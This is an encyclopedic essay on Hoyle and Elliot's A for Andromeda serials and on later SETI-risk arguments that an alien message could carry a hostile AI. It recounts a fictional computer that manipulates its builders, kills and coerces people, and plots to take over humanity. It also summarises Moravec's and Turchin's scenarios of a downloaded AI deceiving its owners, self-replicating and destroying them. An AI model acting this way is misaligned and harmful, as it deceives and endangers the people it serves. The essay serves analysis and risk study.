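# A for Andromeda: the story of an alien signal that builds a hostile machine, and its use in arguments about SETI

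## The 1961 serial and novel: how the machine is built and gains power

*A for Andromeda* is a British science fiction serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the BBC writer John Elliot. The BBC broadcast it in seven weekly parts from 3 October to 14 November 1961, and a novel of the same name followed in February 1962. In the story, radio astronomers pick up an artificial signal from the direction of Andromeda, find that it contains plans for a computer, and build it. The computer then shows them how to make a living woman, becomes indispensable to the British government, and proves to have an aim of its own. Later writers have cited the plot as a warning that an alien message could endanger the people who decode it.

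### Origins, broadcast and reception

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mainly uses radio telescopes to listen for signals that look artificial. Auxiliary Memory's *Forgotten Science Fiction* recounts that the American astronomer Frank Drake pioneered SETI in 1960 with Project Ozma, and that his work inspired Hoyle. Ozma found no alien civilizations, but Hoyle imagined a search that succeeded. The mood around the early searches was hopeful. In *Static Connection*, a review of the novel, Nicoll (2018) recalls that people could then reasonably picture clubs of civilizations too far apart to invade one another, which would have to settle for peaceful conversation. Hoyle's plot depends on the possibility that aliens could invade through conversation alone.

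Hoyle worked on how stars make the chemical elements, defended the steady state theory of the universe and coined the name "Big Bang" for its rival. A 2005 review of a biography in American Scientist ranked him among the "most capable and controversial theorists" of the twentieth century. He also wrote novels. Norman James, a BBC designer who wanted to move into production, asked about the rights to one of them, *Ossian's Ride*, and learned that Hoyle would rather write something new for television. According to We Are Cult's *Sixty Years Of ‘A for Andromeda’*, Hoyle explained the plot to people from the BBC over a couple of hours in a Cambridge pub. The BBC offered him 250 guineas for the idea. He asked for 1,000 and settled for 700.

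Elliot, then assistant head of the BBC's script department, turned the outline into scripts. When the publisher Souvenir Press asked about a novel in May 1961, he replied that the concept was Hoyle's but that the characterisation, dialogue and plot structure were his own. He later wrote the novel as well. So the alien science is Hoyle's, while the ministers, generals and salesmen who keep the machine running owe more to Elliot. Elliot also made the title character, Andromeda, a young woman, though Hoyle had thought of the character as androgynous. The part went to Julie Christie, who was still at drama school.

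About 7.5 million people watched the first episode, and 12.9 million were watching by the end. Critics were divided. *The Times* reported that the serial "starts well", but the *Daily Herald*'s critic said he would not watch the other six episodes. Forster (1961), in his *Spectator* column *Fair Coz*, thought Hoyle's idea was promising but that Elliot's dramatisation weighed it down. Viewers told BBC researchers that the serial was slow and full of scientific terms, but they liked it more as it went on. In October 1962 *Books*, the review column of Caltech's magazine, called the novel's concept intriguing and its execution slapdash.

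The BBC later junked its copies, and accounts disagree about what is left. Marcus (2018), in *A for Andromeda*, says that about eleven minutes survive and mentions a belief that one episode is in private hands. That was the position before 2005, when a collector donated a film print of the sixth episode, "The Face of the Tiger". The inventory at We Are Cult, which includes the later finds, lists the sixth episode without its introduction, the final reel of the seventh, and a handful of clips from the first five. A complete sound recording of the seventh episode and photographs of the screen taken throughout the run also survive.

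### From signal to machine

The story opens in 1970, shortly before a giant radio telescope opens at Bouldershaw Fell. In this future Britain is a minor power that depends on the United States for its defence, and the telescope is one of the few things it can be proud of. During routine tests the telescope picks up a signal that no natural source could have produced. John Fleming, the angry young scientist who designed the telescope with his colleague Dennis Bridger, takes the recording to a computing institute in London and works out that the message contains the design of a computer far more powerful than any on Earth, a program for it to run, and data for the program.

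The signal cannot act until people on Earth supply the components, electricity and staff, so they must first decide whether to build the machine at all. In the novel, the Minister raises the best objection. Oikofuge, a blog that reviews Hoyle's collaborations, quotes the scene in which the Minister asks whether it is likely that beings who have never had contact with Earth have "conveniently sent us the design and programme" for a kind of machine that Earth already has. Fleming answers that, likely or not, it has happened. Nobody pursues the Minister's observation that the message suits its recipients suspiciously well.

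Retellings differ on whether Fleming wants the computer built. In Nicoll's account, the government builds it despite his profound concerns. In We Are Cult's, he impatiently presses the government to build it and only afterwards decides that it is too dangerous to keep. The second version fits better with the scene in the Minister's office and with the *Radio Times* listing for a later episode, which describes Fleming as the man who built the computer. It also helps explain why his later warnings carry so little weight, since he is asking officials to abandon a project that he talked them into.

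The government builds the machine at Thorness, a rocket research base in a remote part of Scotland, under the Ministry of Defence and with American officers observing. Britain stands to own the most powerful computer in the world, and very few people know that it exists. This secrecy removes the first chance to stop the project, because no outside scientist can examine the design or ask what the program is for. Anyone inside who has doubts must take them to the ministry that wants the results. The authorities keep the only copy of the plans in a vault on the base, and Fleming has no key.

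Although secrecy keeps scientists out of the project, Bridger sells information about it to Intel, a fictional international business cartel unrelated to the later chip company. Judy Adamson, a security agent who works as the base's press officer, confronts him, and he falls from a cliff while running away. Intel loses its informant but returns later in the story as a respectable customer.

### How the machine gets a human body

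Once the operators switch the computer on, it starts asking questions. According to the Caltech reviewer, it first prints out figures that the scientists recognise as the relative spacings of the hydrogen atom's energy levels. When they feed that information back in, the machine replies with the structure of carbon, and then that of protein molecules.

Without this exchange, the plot would not explain how a message from so far away could describe a human being. In the serial the signal comes from the Andromeda galaxy, about two and a half million light-years away. The publisher's blurb at Risingshadow's *A for Andromeda* places the source in the constellation, two hundred light-years away, and the Caltech reviewer's figure of 200 million light-years matches neither. Even at two hundred light-years, the signal would have left around 1770, from senders who had never been in touch with Earth.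 They didn't need to know anything about humans, because hydrogen is the same everywhere. The program can start with it for any audience able to build the machine, then use the replies to narrow down its hosts' chemistry. At Thorness, the staff supply the facts about themselves through their replies. Skulls in the Stars' *The Andromeda Anthology, by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot* (2025) singles out as one of the book's pleasures the idea that the best message to send would be a machine able to reason and talk with whoever received it.

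Each answer in the exchange is textbook science that any researcher would happily share, so none looks like a concession. By the end, the computer knows the chemical and genetic basis of life on Earth.

The computer then begins to give instructions, which a biologist brought in by the base, Madeleine Dawnay, follows to synthesise living cells. Fleming objects that whatever they are making may not act in humanity's interests. He has no proof, and Dawnay has created the first artificial life in history, so she continues. The cells lead to a larger creature, a sort of jellyfish with one huge eye, which the staff nickname Cyclops. The machine can communicate with it electrically, though not well.

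Skulls in the Stars describes Fleming's fears as hard to believe because he is so arrogant, impulsive and often drunk. A reader who reacts this way is responding to him much as the officials at Thorness do.

The design includes two exposed high-voltage terminals whose function nobody can explain. Fleming suspects they are meant to let the machine reach a brain directly, and comes to believe they affect people standing nearby. BFI's *The Murderer*, a catalogue record that reprints the *Radio Times* synopsis of 31 October 1961, says that the machine's contact with the creature was haphazard and that Fleming, "against his better judgment", suggested wiring the two together. This suggestion makes it hard to read him as the lone voice of caution. The result was still unsatisfactory. The computer, trying to learn more about humanity, then compelled an assistant named Christine to take hold of a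 terminal, and the current killed her.

It is less clear whether the machine meant to kill her. Nicoll calls the event a destructive scan, which would mean the machine had to kill her to get the information. We Are Cult describes the killing as inadvertent. In both accounts, the machine gained the full description of a human being that it had lacked.

The project should have stopped after Christine's death, because the equipment that killed her was an unexplained part of the alien design and Fleming had already voiced suspicions about it. According to *A for Andromeda*, an undated online synopsis, the authorities dismissed the death as an accident. The computer next produced instructions for a human embryo. Fleming demanded that his colleagues kill the embryo, but they refused. Within months it grew into an adult woman who looked just like Christine, except that she was blonde and Christine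 had been dark-haired. The staff named her Andromeda. The machine no longer needed Cyclops and destroyed her.

The computer can now act through Andromeda, who can talk to ministers, walk around the base and work with her hands. She communicates with it through the terminals, and it punishes her when she disobeys. The scientists have achieved an unprecedented result in biology, and so far only Fleming, among those on the project, sees a reason to give it up.

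### Missiles, medicine and the Intel deal

Until this point the project has been an expensive curiosity. A foreign power then starts sending missiles into orbit over Britain to show that nobody can shoot them down. In the sixth episode, according to Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki's *A for Andromeda*, the American General Vandenberg explains that the missiles are meant to show the world that his side has "no means of... retaliation". Andromeda and the computer work out how to intercept them, and Thorness brings one down.

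After this success, Fleming is asking the government to give up a working defence against nuclear attack, rather than just an experiment, because of a suspicion about motives, while a hostile power is flying weapons overhead. Understandably, he loses. The government resolves to use Andromeda for industry and economic planning as well as defence, and the armed forces take over the project. Military need thus removes the second chance to stop, because the people with the authority to switch the machine off now depend on it. Nicoll judges the novel's politicians more harshly, reading them as so self-serving that they might carry on even if they believed the machine meant to exterminate humanity, as long as it happened after their own deaths.

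The computer's next gift is a healing enzyme. In Nicoll's account of the novel, the computer burns Andromeda's hands to punish her and then has to provide something to heal them, and the remedy works on anyone. The government sells the rights to the enzyme to Kaufmann, the representative of Intel, the cartel that had been buying secrets from Bridger. Fleming is horrified, and his protests and interference lose him his access to the computer at about this time. The deal removes a third chance to shut the machine down, because doing so would now mean disappointing a commercial partner and giving up income. It also sends one of the machine's products into the world before anyone has established that the machine is safe. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *A for Andromeda* sums up the government's motive as temptation by weapons and biological miracles.

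Dawnay is the first of the senior staff to change her mind. She agrees to help Fleming by entering a program meant to convince the computer that Andromeda is dead. Andromeda finds and reverses it, and the computer responds by corrupting the formula for the enzyme, a product people had learned to trust. In the summary of the surviving episode, Dawnay and her assistants fall gravely ill as a result. In the undated synopsis, the enzyme is instead an attempt on Fleming's life that misses him and kills some laboratory staff. Both versions could be partly right, since the story continues into a seventh episode, but the machine's motive is retaliation in the first and killing Fleming in the second.

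By 1972 Fleming has worked out the correct formula and saved Dawnay. Dawnay, Judy Adamson and Professor Reinhart, who heads the scientific team, now agree with him that the machine must be destroyed. Two years earlier the four of them might have been able to stop the project, but the military now runs it and they have no say. Fleming talks his way into the computer room and wrecks the machine with an axe. Andromeda, released from its control, opens the safe and burns the plans. The signal from space has already stopped, so the project cannot record it again. The destruction looks final because the rule that had helped to shut out independent scrutiny also forbade keeping copies elsewhere.

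Fleming and Andromeda escape to an island near the base, and soldiers follow them. Andromeda falls into a deep pool in a cave and seems to drown, although she returns in the sequel. The soldiers take Fleming back to Thorness.

Her change of sides is the only thing the machine had not planned for. Marcus attributes it to Fleming's admiration and human influence, while We Are Cult attributes it to human qualities she discovers in herself. Either way, the machine's need for a human being to deal with humans led to both its greatest gain and its weakness, because she could turn against it.

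### What the machine intends

The machine compels Christine to touch the terminal, hurts Andromeda to keep her obedient, poisons a medicine and, through Andromeda, tries to kill Fleming. These acts show that it will harm people to learn what it wants to know and to protect its work, but they do not by themselves show a plan to conquer the Earth. Marcus writes that the machine became dangerous when Fleming interfered with it. Most of the violence fits that description, but Christine's death does not, because she was no threat to the machine and died before Fleming and Dawnay tried their deception.

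Fleming suspects the machine's larger aim while it is still making cells, but only because a stranger has asked for something without saying why. His suspicion remains an inference for a long time, until Andromeda confirms it. In Nicoll's account of the novel, she tells Fleming that the plan is to replace humanity with the computer's creator, and sees no reason to hide it because the machine is so much cleverer than the people around it. In the serial, she confesses after failing to kill him that she is the computer's slave and that it is working to take over humanity. The retellings do not settle whether the machine means to replace humanity or to rule it.

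Andromeda is a good source on the machine's aims because she is linked to it, but she knows about its makers only through the machine, so she is a poor source on what they wanted. She tells Fleming about the machine's aims late in the story and in private, so the officials who overruled him earlier were not ignoring proof. But they failed to decide what evidence would make them stop, and each new benefit made stopping harder. The sequel reopens the question of whether Fleming was right about the makers as well as the machine. According to *Dani Zweig's Belated Reviews*, the computer's purposes in that book turn out to be better than the scientists who wanted to shut it down had understood.

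## The sequel, The Andromeda Breakthrough, and the senders' purpose

The BBC broadcast the sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, in six parts from 28 June to 2 August 1962. Its plot depends on a second computer, which Intel built from a stolen copy of the plans that Andromeda burned at Thorness. Her fire had seemed to destroy the last description of the machine on Earth. Hoyle and Elliot wrote the scripts together and published the story as a novel in 1964.

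Hoyle was unhappy with the serial. One reason, according to Television Heaven's *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, was that the BBC declined to pay a £300 option fee to keep Julie Christie. She took a film part instead, and Susan Hampshire replaced her as Andromeda. Elliot, who produced the serial and directed some of it, also pushed the story towards coups and corporate plotting. Hoyle later described the production as close to a disaster, and its ratings were lower than the first serial's. The novel did little better with reviewers. Zweig gives it two stars, compared with three for the first book. Muddled Ramblings' *Andromeda Breakthrough* (2011) is positive about some of the ideas but not the prose, and singles out the phrase "jerked slowly".

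### The second computer

The fullest account of the novel's plot is a Danish reader's synopsis at LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site. Andromeda has not drowned, and Fleming rescues her. They flee through a storm to the hut of Preen, an anarchistic hermit with an automatic rifle, who helps them fight off armed men from Intel. They then go to the police, who hold them until Fleming's superiors collect them. Kaufmann, the Intel man who bought the rights to the healing enzyme in the first story, kidnaps them and takes them to Azaran, a small oil state on the Persian Gulf. Intel has already lured Dawnay there, although in the episode summaries of TMDB's *Season 1 (1962)* it kidnaps her too.

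Intel needs all three because the stolen plans have given it a computer that it cannot use properly. Andromeda gets the machine working, although she is dying because her blood lacks an ingredient. Colonel Salim, an officer close to Azaran's president, then attempts a coup with Intel's backing. Mademoiselle Gamboul, Intel's senior representative in the country, has Salim killed and rules through the elected but weak president. Vineyard (2022), in *A for Andromeda [and] Andromeda Breakthrough*, describes the new computer as influencing her. The first machine had to make itself useful to a whole government, but this one needs only one powerful company representative.

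The most likely source of the stolen plans is Bridger, Fleming's colleague. According to IMDb's episode guide, he has sold out to Intel by the second episode of the first serial, while Fleming is still decoding the message. If he was the source, the leak began before anyone had built the computer or seen it kill. Fleming's axe and Andromeda's fire came about two years too late to contain the design. Destroying the computer at Thorness also left the world worse off in one respect, because it gave Intel a monopoly: the signal had stopped, so the British could not build another machine.

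### The bacterium and its cure

Storms grow worse throughout the serial, and most of the episodes have weather titles, from "Cold Front" to "Hurricane". A new bacterium in the sea causes the storms by removing nitrogen from the air. Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the atmosphere, so as it disappears, the air pressure over the oceans falls and the winds become violent. People begin to have trouble breathing. According to a forecast in the novel, humanity has a year left at most.

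Some summaries of the serial, including TheTVDB's *Hurricane* (2009), give an alien enzyme as the cause instead. The novel's version makes better sense because a bacterium can reproduce. An enzyme is a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, so it could not multiply from a laboratory spill until it filled the oceans.

The bacterium comes from one of Dawnay's failed experiments at Thorness, where she followed the first computer's instructions to synthesise DNA while it was still running. According to Muddled Ramblings, the scientists poured their samples of this unknown form of life down the drain. That detail matters most for deciding who is to blame. The scientists' only punishment is a severe scolding from a minor character.

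In Azaran, Andromeda uses the second computer to work out a remedy, and Dawnay makes it. In the novel the remedy is another bacterium, also built from synthesised DNA, which destroys the first. Nitrogen then bubbles back out of the sea and the weather settles. Both organisms depend on the idea, still new in 1962, that the essential part of a living thing is information, which a radio signal could carry as well as a cell could. The Silver Scream's *Andromeda Breakthrough* quotes Dawnay's irreverent definition of life as "a spot of soot", with a few other ingredients and some water stirred in.

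Intel intends to sell the remedy on its own terms. In the last episode, Kaufmann locks Gamboul out of the palace during a hurricane, which kills her, and he takes her place. He plans to send samples to Britain through a visiting scientist, Professor Neilsen, so that the British can manufacture the remedy and will be in Intel's debt. But Dawnay first persuades the president to tell the United Nations that the remedy is a gift from Azaran. Kaufmann falls from power, and the remedy goes out to the world.

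### Why the senders sent the message

Fleming learns the purpose of the message only at the end. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Andromeda Breakthrough, The*, the senders practise social engineering on other worlds by giving them "salutary shocks". They have found that races living around yellow stars, such as the Sun, tend to wipe themselves out, with nuclear weapons or otherwise, and the message is meant to prevent that.

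The fan wiki Tropedia's *A for Andromeda* explains more clearly how a murderous computer could help. Andromeda reveals that the senders made the first machine brutal on purpose, so that people would take control of it and of their own future. The reasoning seems to be that a species able to build such a machine will soon have other inventions that could destroy it, so the senders give it an early one that behaves badly enough to make people take control. If the species masters the machine, it has learned what it needs to survive. Fleming suggests that the senders also planned to bring the world to the brink of disaster.

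In his *A for Andromeda*, Marcus describes a different scheme, in which the senders believed they could save other races by telling them what they had been through and showing them a way forward, which would require some tyranny. He calls this "inhuman arrogance". Under this scheme people should submit to the machine's rule for their own good, whereas Tropedia says the rule is meant to provoke them into overthrowing it. The title of the last episode, "The Roman Peace", fits Marcus's version, since the Romans kept the peace by conquering their neighbours, but the ending fits Tropedia's, because the humans take charge and suffer no punishment for it.

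The senders appear briefly, when Andromeda shows Fleming pictures of motionless figures on a planet under a blue sun. On television the sender is something static, fed by pipes, that could be a creature or the machinery housing one. The blue sun is an odd choice, because one would expect a yellow sun if the senders went through the same crisis as the yellow-star races. Blue stars also burn out far too quickly for life to evolve on their planets at the pace it did on Earth, as Hoyle, an astronomer, would have known. Perhaps the senders moved there from somewhere else. They have survived by becoming something that hardly seems alive, which makes them a doubtful model for anyone else.

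Fleming gains control of the machine without destroying it. When he finds that the second computer has survived the storms intact, he eyes a fire axe but this time doesn't use it. In the novel he has Andromeda reset the computer, which presumably removes the purposes that came with the program and leaves a machine that people can direct. A LibraryThing reviewer takes his restraint as the moral of both books, because it shows Fleming has understood that ambitious people are more dangerous than the knowledge they misuse.

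But his control depends heavily on Andromeda, who performs the reset and was herself made by the first machine. In the Danish synopsis, Fleming and Dawnay produce the ingredient missing from her blood, but the English-language reviewer describes her as still dying in the final chapter. If she dies, humanity will still have the computer but no one who can communicate with it directly.

### Does the sequel clear the machine?

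Nicoll's reading of the machine is more hostile than Zweig's, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because Nicoll describes what the machine does in the first novel and Zweig describes why someone might have wanted it to do that. Zweig groups the books with Hoyle's earlier fiction, in which information from space is dangerous but also has considerable potential for good.

Under the new explanation, the machine killed Christine and burned Andromeda's hands as a matter of deliberate policy, and the senders' good intentions hardly excuse that. The plan also puts whole species at risk, because it works only if somebody rebels in time, and most of the people in authority at Thorness never did.

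The evidence for the kinder explanation is also weak, because it comes from Andromeda, who still knows the senders only through their machine. A hostile computer threatened with an axe would have every reason to supply such an explanation, so Fleming had grounds to doubt it. SF Encyclopedia, for its part, finds the senders' motive implausible as storytelling. Hoyle and Elliot evidently want the audience to believe the explanation, though, since they have Fleming, the most suspicious character in the story, put his suspicion aside.

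Even if the explanation is true, Fleming could not have discovered it earlier, because a machine built to provoke a rebellion behaves exactly like one built to conquer until its hosts rebel. He was right to resist the first computer either way, since he was either defending the planet from hostile senders or doing what benevolent ones hoped someone would do.

Wrecking the computer is harder to defend, because of the bacterium. It had already left the base when Fleming destroyed the machine, and only the alien computer could design a cure. If Bridger had been honest and Intel had never obtained the plans, humanity would have had a year to live and no machine to consult. Because the rescue depended on Intel's theft, it is also harder to believe Fleming's idea that the senders planned the near-disaster. They would have had to rely on the scientists' carelessness to release the organism, and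 then on somebody still having a working computer when the storms came. The second assumption is reasonable only if they expected their hosts to bring the machine under control and keep it.

The sequel reverses the first story's verdict on the senders and softens its verdict on the machine, but the message is just as dangerous as before. The computer and the humans share the blame for the bacterium. The Danish synopsis calls it one of the Thorness computer's tricks, and the computer did supply the instructions, but scientists let it out of the building. Intel then tried to profit from the cure. The English-language reviewer's emphasis on ambition fits Intel well but the scientists badly. The scientists poured the samples away because they were careless with something they did not understand, not to gain power. Such carelessness is a more ordinary failing than ambition, and probably a harder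 one to guard against.

### The remakes

Italian television remade the story in five parts in 1971 as *A come Andromeda*, and BBC Four remade it as a single film, first shown on 27 March 2006. Both adapt only *A for Andromeda*, so they leave out the sequel's explanation of the message.

Andromeda sacrifices herself at the end of the 2006 film, and Vineyard notes that the new ending leaves no room for the events of *The Andromeda Breakthrough*. Richard Fell, who wrote the film, had 85 minutes for a plot that had filled seven episodes, and he moved the action from a radio telescope to a signals intelligence station. Vineyard thinks the cuts reduce the story to a basic Frankenstein tale. *A for Andromeda*, a review from April 2006, complains that the staff keep the backup discs in the same room as the computer only because the plot requires it. In the 1961 version, a copy was already abroad.

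## The case that an alien message could be dangerous

Several writers have argued that the danger in *A for Andromeda* could be real, because a search for aliens might find a malicious message whose content harms those who decode it and act on it. The argument developed over thirty years, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Few of these writers mention Hoyle's serial, though it is much older than Moravec's book.

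### Programs that travel as signals

Moravec thought that a mind could become a program and move between machines. His article *After Life* (1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes copying a brain into a computer layer by layer and beaming the resulting mind between planets by laser. A hostile mind could travel the same way. *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, a 2008 article by the Russian researcher Alexey Turchin, summarises the scenario in *Mind Children*. In the scenario, people download an artificial intelligence through SETI, and it promises its owners new opportunities. It then deceives them, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts and uses the planet's resources to send copies to other worlds.

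Unlike Hoyle's computer, whose goal seems to be control of the Earth, Moravec's program would use the Earth mainly to transmit copies of itself. It would go on spreading even if its makers had died out or changed their minds. *After Life* does not mention Hoyle's serial.

Edge's *Interstellar Viruses* makes a similar argument without assuming hostility. It quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that instead of sending a picture of a cat, "you can send the cat itself". Life that could take digital form would travel at the speed of light, and sending it would be worthwhile even if very few copies reached a civilization with computers. When the essayist described this theory to the physicist Edward Teller, Teller suggested writing a science fiction book about it. The essayist replied that somebody probably had, but the essay does not say who.

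### Carrigan and decontamination

Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab near Chicago, brought the worry to SETI researchers. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan (2004) argued that signals might carry harmful information, just as material from space could contaminate the Earth biologically, a remote but recognised possibility. He wanted researchers to work out how to decontaminate a received message by checking or treating it so that people could study it safely. At this stage he mainly feared that a signal might infect computers directly, as a virus does. Programmers objected that aliens could hardly write a virus for machines they had never seen.

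Carrigan's 2006 paper, *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?*, makes a stronger argument that doesn't depend on a virus. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes its central claim, that a message could easily be so large that its "underlying intent" would not be apparent. Carrigan estimated that a desktop operating system takes up about one gigabyte, and an education through graduate school one to ten gigabytes. Nobody could read that much code line by line and be sure of its purpose.

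According to *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of a 2003 Space.com report, he also expected a signal to carry some lure to get its hosts to help the senders. He expected the senders to compress the message and include instructions for unpacking it. But he thought researchers could handle a message of under a hundred kilobytes, repeating every ten seconds or so, without many precautions.

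The 2004 paper does not list Hoyle in its references; Centauri Dreams made the comparison between Carrigan's ideas and *A for Andromeda*. Carrigan had also written fiction on the subject. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Carrigan, Richard A* lists *The Siren Stars*, a novel he wrote with his wife Nancy and serialised in 1970, in which the first intelligent messages from another star present a dire challenge.

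### Turchin's version of the story

Turchin cites Hoyle by name and treats the story as the origin of the idea. His 2018 revision, *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, again begins with the plot. It accurately describes the signal, the computer, the creation of Andromeda and the military technology, and how greed for the technology overcame the first suspicions.

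His account of the ending is less accurate. In the 2008 article, he writes that the characters destroy the computer "and the girl dies", which is defensible for the first story alone, since Andromeda seems to drown soon afterwards. In the revision, he writes that they destroy the computer, "killing the girl", but in the plot its destruction frees her.

Turchin also leaves out *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, where the senders turn out to have meant well, although he discusses that possibility. He suggests that friendly aliens might know that most young civilizations destroy themselves and might send an artificial intelligence to prevent it. If a civilization has a 1 per cent chance of surviving unaided, and a downloaded program has a 50 per cent chance of saving it and a 50 per cent chance of destroying it, running the program makes survival fifty times more likely. Hoyle and Elliot's senders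 reason in much the same way, so the sequel would have given Turchin an example of the exception to his argument.

### What the message would contain

Turchin calls the use of a malicious message a "SETI-attack" and describes one with five parts: a beacon, a language lesson, bait, plans for a computer, and a program. The beacon only has to attract astronomers. It might be a star inside a Dyson sphere, a vast and obviously artificial structure that collects the star's light. A weaker radio source nearby repeats the rest of the message so that receivers can recover any parts lost to noise.

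The language lesson uses pictures. Turchin expects most civilizations to understand images because eyes have evolved independently many times on Earth. Anyone who can build a radio receiver must also know about resistors, capacitors and transistors, so the senders can show each component beside a symbol and then use the symbols to draw a circuit diagram.

The computer in the diagram can be very simple. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can have as few as six commands, yet with enough time and memory it can run any program that a larger machine can. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) likewise notes that software as different as a game of tic-tac-toe and a complex simulation reduces to a few basic operations. *Algorithmic communication with extraterrestrial intelligence* suggests teaching those operations through examples of true and false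 sums, or describing a network of logic circuits that can carry them out.

At Thorness, the government had to build the alien computer, which took money, a site and a large staff. Turchin expects people to emulate such a computer in software on a machine they already own. That would remove the main practical obstacle in Hoyle's plot, because a few people could start the program in private without a minister's approval.

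The recipients would still need a reason to follow the message's instructions. The senders might entice them with cures and cheap energy, power over everyone else who has received the message, protection from a hostile civilization, or access to a galactic library. The message in Hoyle's story promises none of these, and the machine provides benefits only once it is running.

### Why somebody would run it

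Turchin thinks that most people would see the danger of running alien code, but he worries that a public message would reach tens of thousands of people and one of them would run it anyway, perhaps out of curiosity. Even if each of ten thousand people independently had only a one in a thousand chance of running it, the chance that nobody would is about one in 22,000.

Rivalry between governments makes restraint even harder. If one country receives a message and others know roughly where it came from, they will build telescopes and point them at the same place for fear of missing a decisive advantage. The first country may say it has not run the program in the message, but the others cannot check. In the 2008 article, Turchin adds that its pleas for caution would look like an attempt to keep the advantage for itself. If each government believes that the winner will take everything, running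 a dangerous program first can seem safer than letting a rival do so.

In the first story Britain keeps the message secret and faces no such race, so the plot illustrates this part of the argument only weakly. The sequel illustrates it better because Intel has its own computer, so the restraint that Fleming finally forces on Thorness does not bind anyone else.

### Why malicious messages might outnumber honest ones

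Turchin goes beyond the claim that a malicious message could work and argues that such messages may be the most common kind. Humanity spends less than a million dollars on sending messages to possible extraterrestrial civilizations (METI), an amount he puts at about a hundred-millionth of its resources. A program that exists to copy itself would put most of a captured civilization's energy into transmitting. He concludes that such a civilization would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one.

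One captured civilization would then send as many signals as ten million healthy ones. If there are *c* captured civilizations and *h* healthy ones, the malicious share of all signals is

10,000,000 × *c* ÷ (10,000,000 × *c* + *h*).

With one captured civilization and ten million healthy ones, the captured one's share is half. It is 91 per cent with a million healthy ones and 1 per cent with a billion. The multiplier of ten million is low by Turchin's own standards, because ten million times a hundred-millionth of a civilization's resources is only a tenth, and he expects the program to use most of them.

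The calculation's weakest assumption is that healthy civilizations all send as little as Earth does. If they devoted a thousandth of their resources to sending, and a captured civilization devoted a tenth, the multiplier would fall from ten million to a hundred. The calculation also assumes that captured and healthy civilizations have similar resources and transmit for similar lengths of time, and that the chance of detection rises in proportion to the resources devoted to signals. Finally, it assumes that healthy civilizations don't jam the malicious signals or drown them out with warnings.

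Above all, at least one captured civilization has to exist. Turchin replies that the process needs to start only once among perhaps billions of civilizations, and that it could start by accident. A harmless research program designed to send its findings home might change as it was copied and begin to spread like a cancer. Natural selection would then favor messages that more civilizations could understand and that were harder to resist, because those would leave more copies. If civilizations are about 100 million light-years apart and the first appeared five billion years ago, there has been time for fifty rounds of copying.

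Selection also favours messages that keep their hosts' equipment working. A message that tricked its readers into blowing up their planet would leave nobody to send it on, so Turchin thinks it less likely than one that takes over. Carrigan had reasoned similarly about aliens' motives, and Centauri Dreams quotes him as saying that survival of the fittest is the only "ethical" framework one could rely on in them. But Turchin concedes that selection should also have produced many strong signals from different sources, and astronomers do not see them.

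### How long the program would take to arrive

All this depends on the program being small enough to send. Turchin relies on the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI, a small program that can learn and improve itself until it is far more capable. In 2008 Turchin thought that a seed AI might need only hundreds of kilobytes. He compared it to a human baby, and estimated that the genes for building a baby's brain contain 15 megabytes or less.

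In the revised article, the radio source sends 100 bits a second. At that rate, a gigabyte, which is eight billion bits, takes 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years. Current AI models can be much larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they make a file of about a terabyte, a thousand times as large as Turchin's gigabyte.

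In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech rejects Carrigan's theory of infection but accepts Carrigan's much higher estimate that a radio link could carry about 100,000 bits a second.

| What the senders transmit | Size | At 100 bits a second | At 100,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seed AI of 500 kilobytes | 4 million bits | 11 hours | 40 seconds |
| The genes for a human brain | 120 million bits | 2 weeks | 20 minutes |
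| One gigabyte | 8 billion bits | 2.5 years | 22 hours |
| Kimi K2 | 8 trillion bits | 2,500 years | 2.5 years |

At the slower rate of 100 bits a second, a finished model like Kimi K2 would arrive far too late. Turchin thinks a civilization is vulnerable for only a few decades, between building radio telescopes and building its own artificial intelligence. Thirty years of transmission would deliver about 12 gigabytes, so the senders would have to fit everything into that, including the language lesson, or send faster.

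Sending faster is possible, but it gets harder with distance. Leech discusses senders within a few dozen light-years, while Turchin's scenario works best between galaxies, where travel is slow and a signal has the greatest advantage. With the same antennas, a sender 100 million light-years away would need roughly ten trillion times the power of one 30 light-years away. A civilization that had enclosed its star in a Dyson sphere might have that much power to spare. Turchin also imagines a picture made of a billion Dyson spheres, one per dot, which could carry about a gigabyte between galaxies. A single terabyte picture would need a trillion spheres, more than the number of stars in the Milky Way.

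The other option is to send a program that learns after it arrives. Modern AI gives this idea some support, because the code that trains a model is tiny compared with the model it produces. But training also takes vast amounts of data and computing power, which people on Earth would have to supply. Comparing the program to a baby is misleading for the same reason, since a baby's genes work only inside a living cell and the baby then needs years of care. Hoyle's computer does learn this way, from the staff at Thorness. Nobody has shown that a program of a few hundred kilobytes could do the same and still keep its makers' aims. The size of Kimi K2 means that Turchin cannot assume a small seed AI is possible, though it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

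### Why nobody could certify a complex message as safe

Carrigan hoped that researchers could make a message safe before studying it. In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018), the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argue that researchers could not do this with certainty. They begin with messages simple enough to read on paper, such as a stream of 1,902,341 bits that a researcher published as a puzzle. The number equals 7 × 359 × 757, a clue that the bits form seven black-and-white pictures. Once people work that out, they can print the pictures and switch off the computer, and any remaining danger lies in what the pictures mean.

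That stream is about 240 kilobytes long, well within the range that Turchin gave for a seed AI, so a small message is not necessarily safe. A message's safety depends on whether people can read it without carrying out instructions that came with it.

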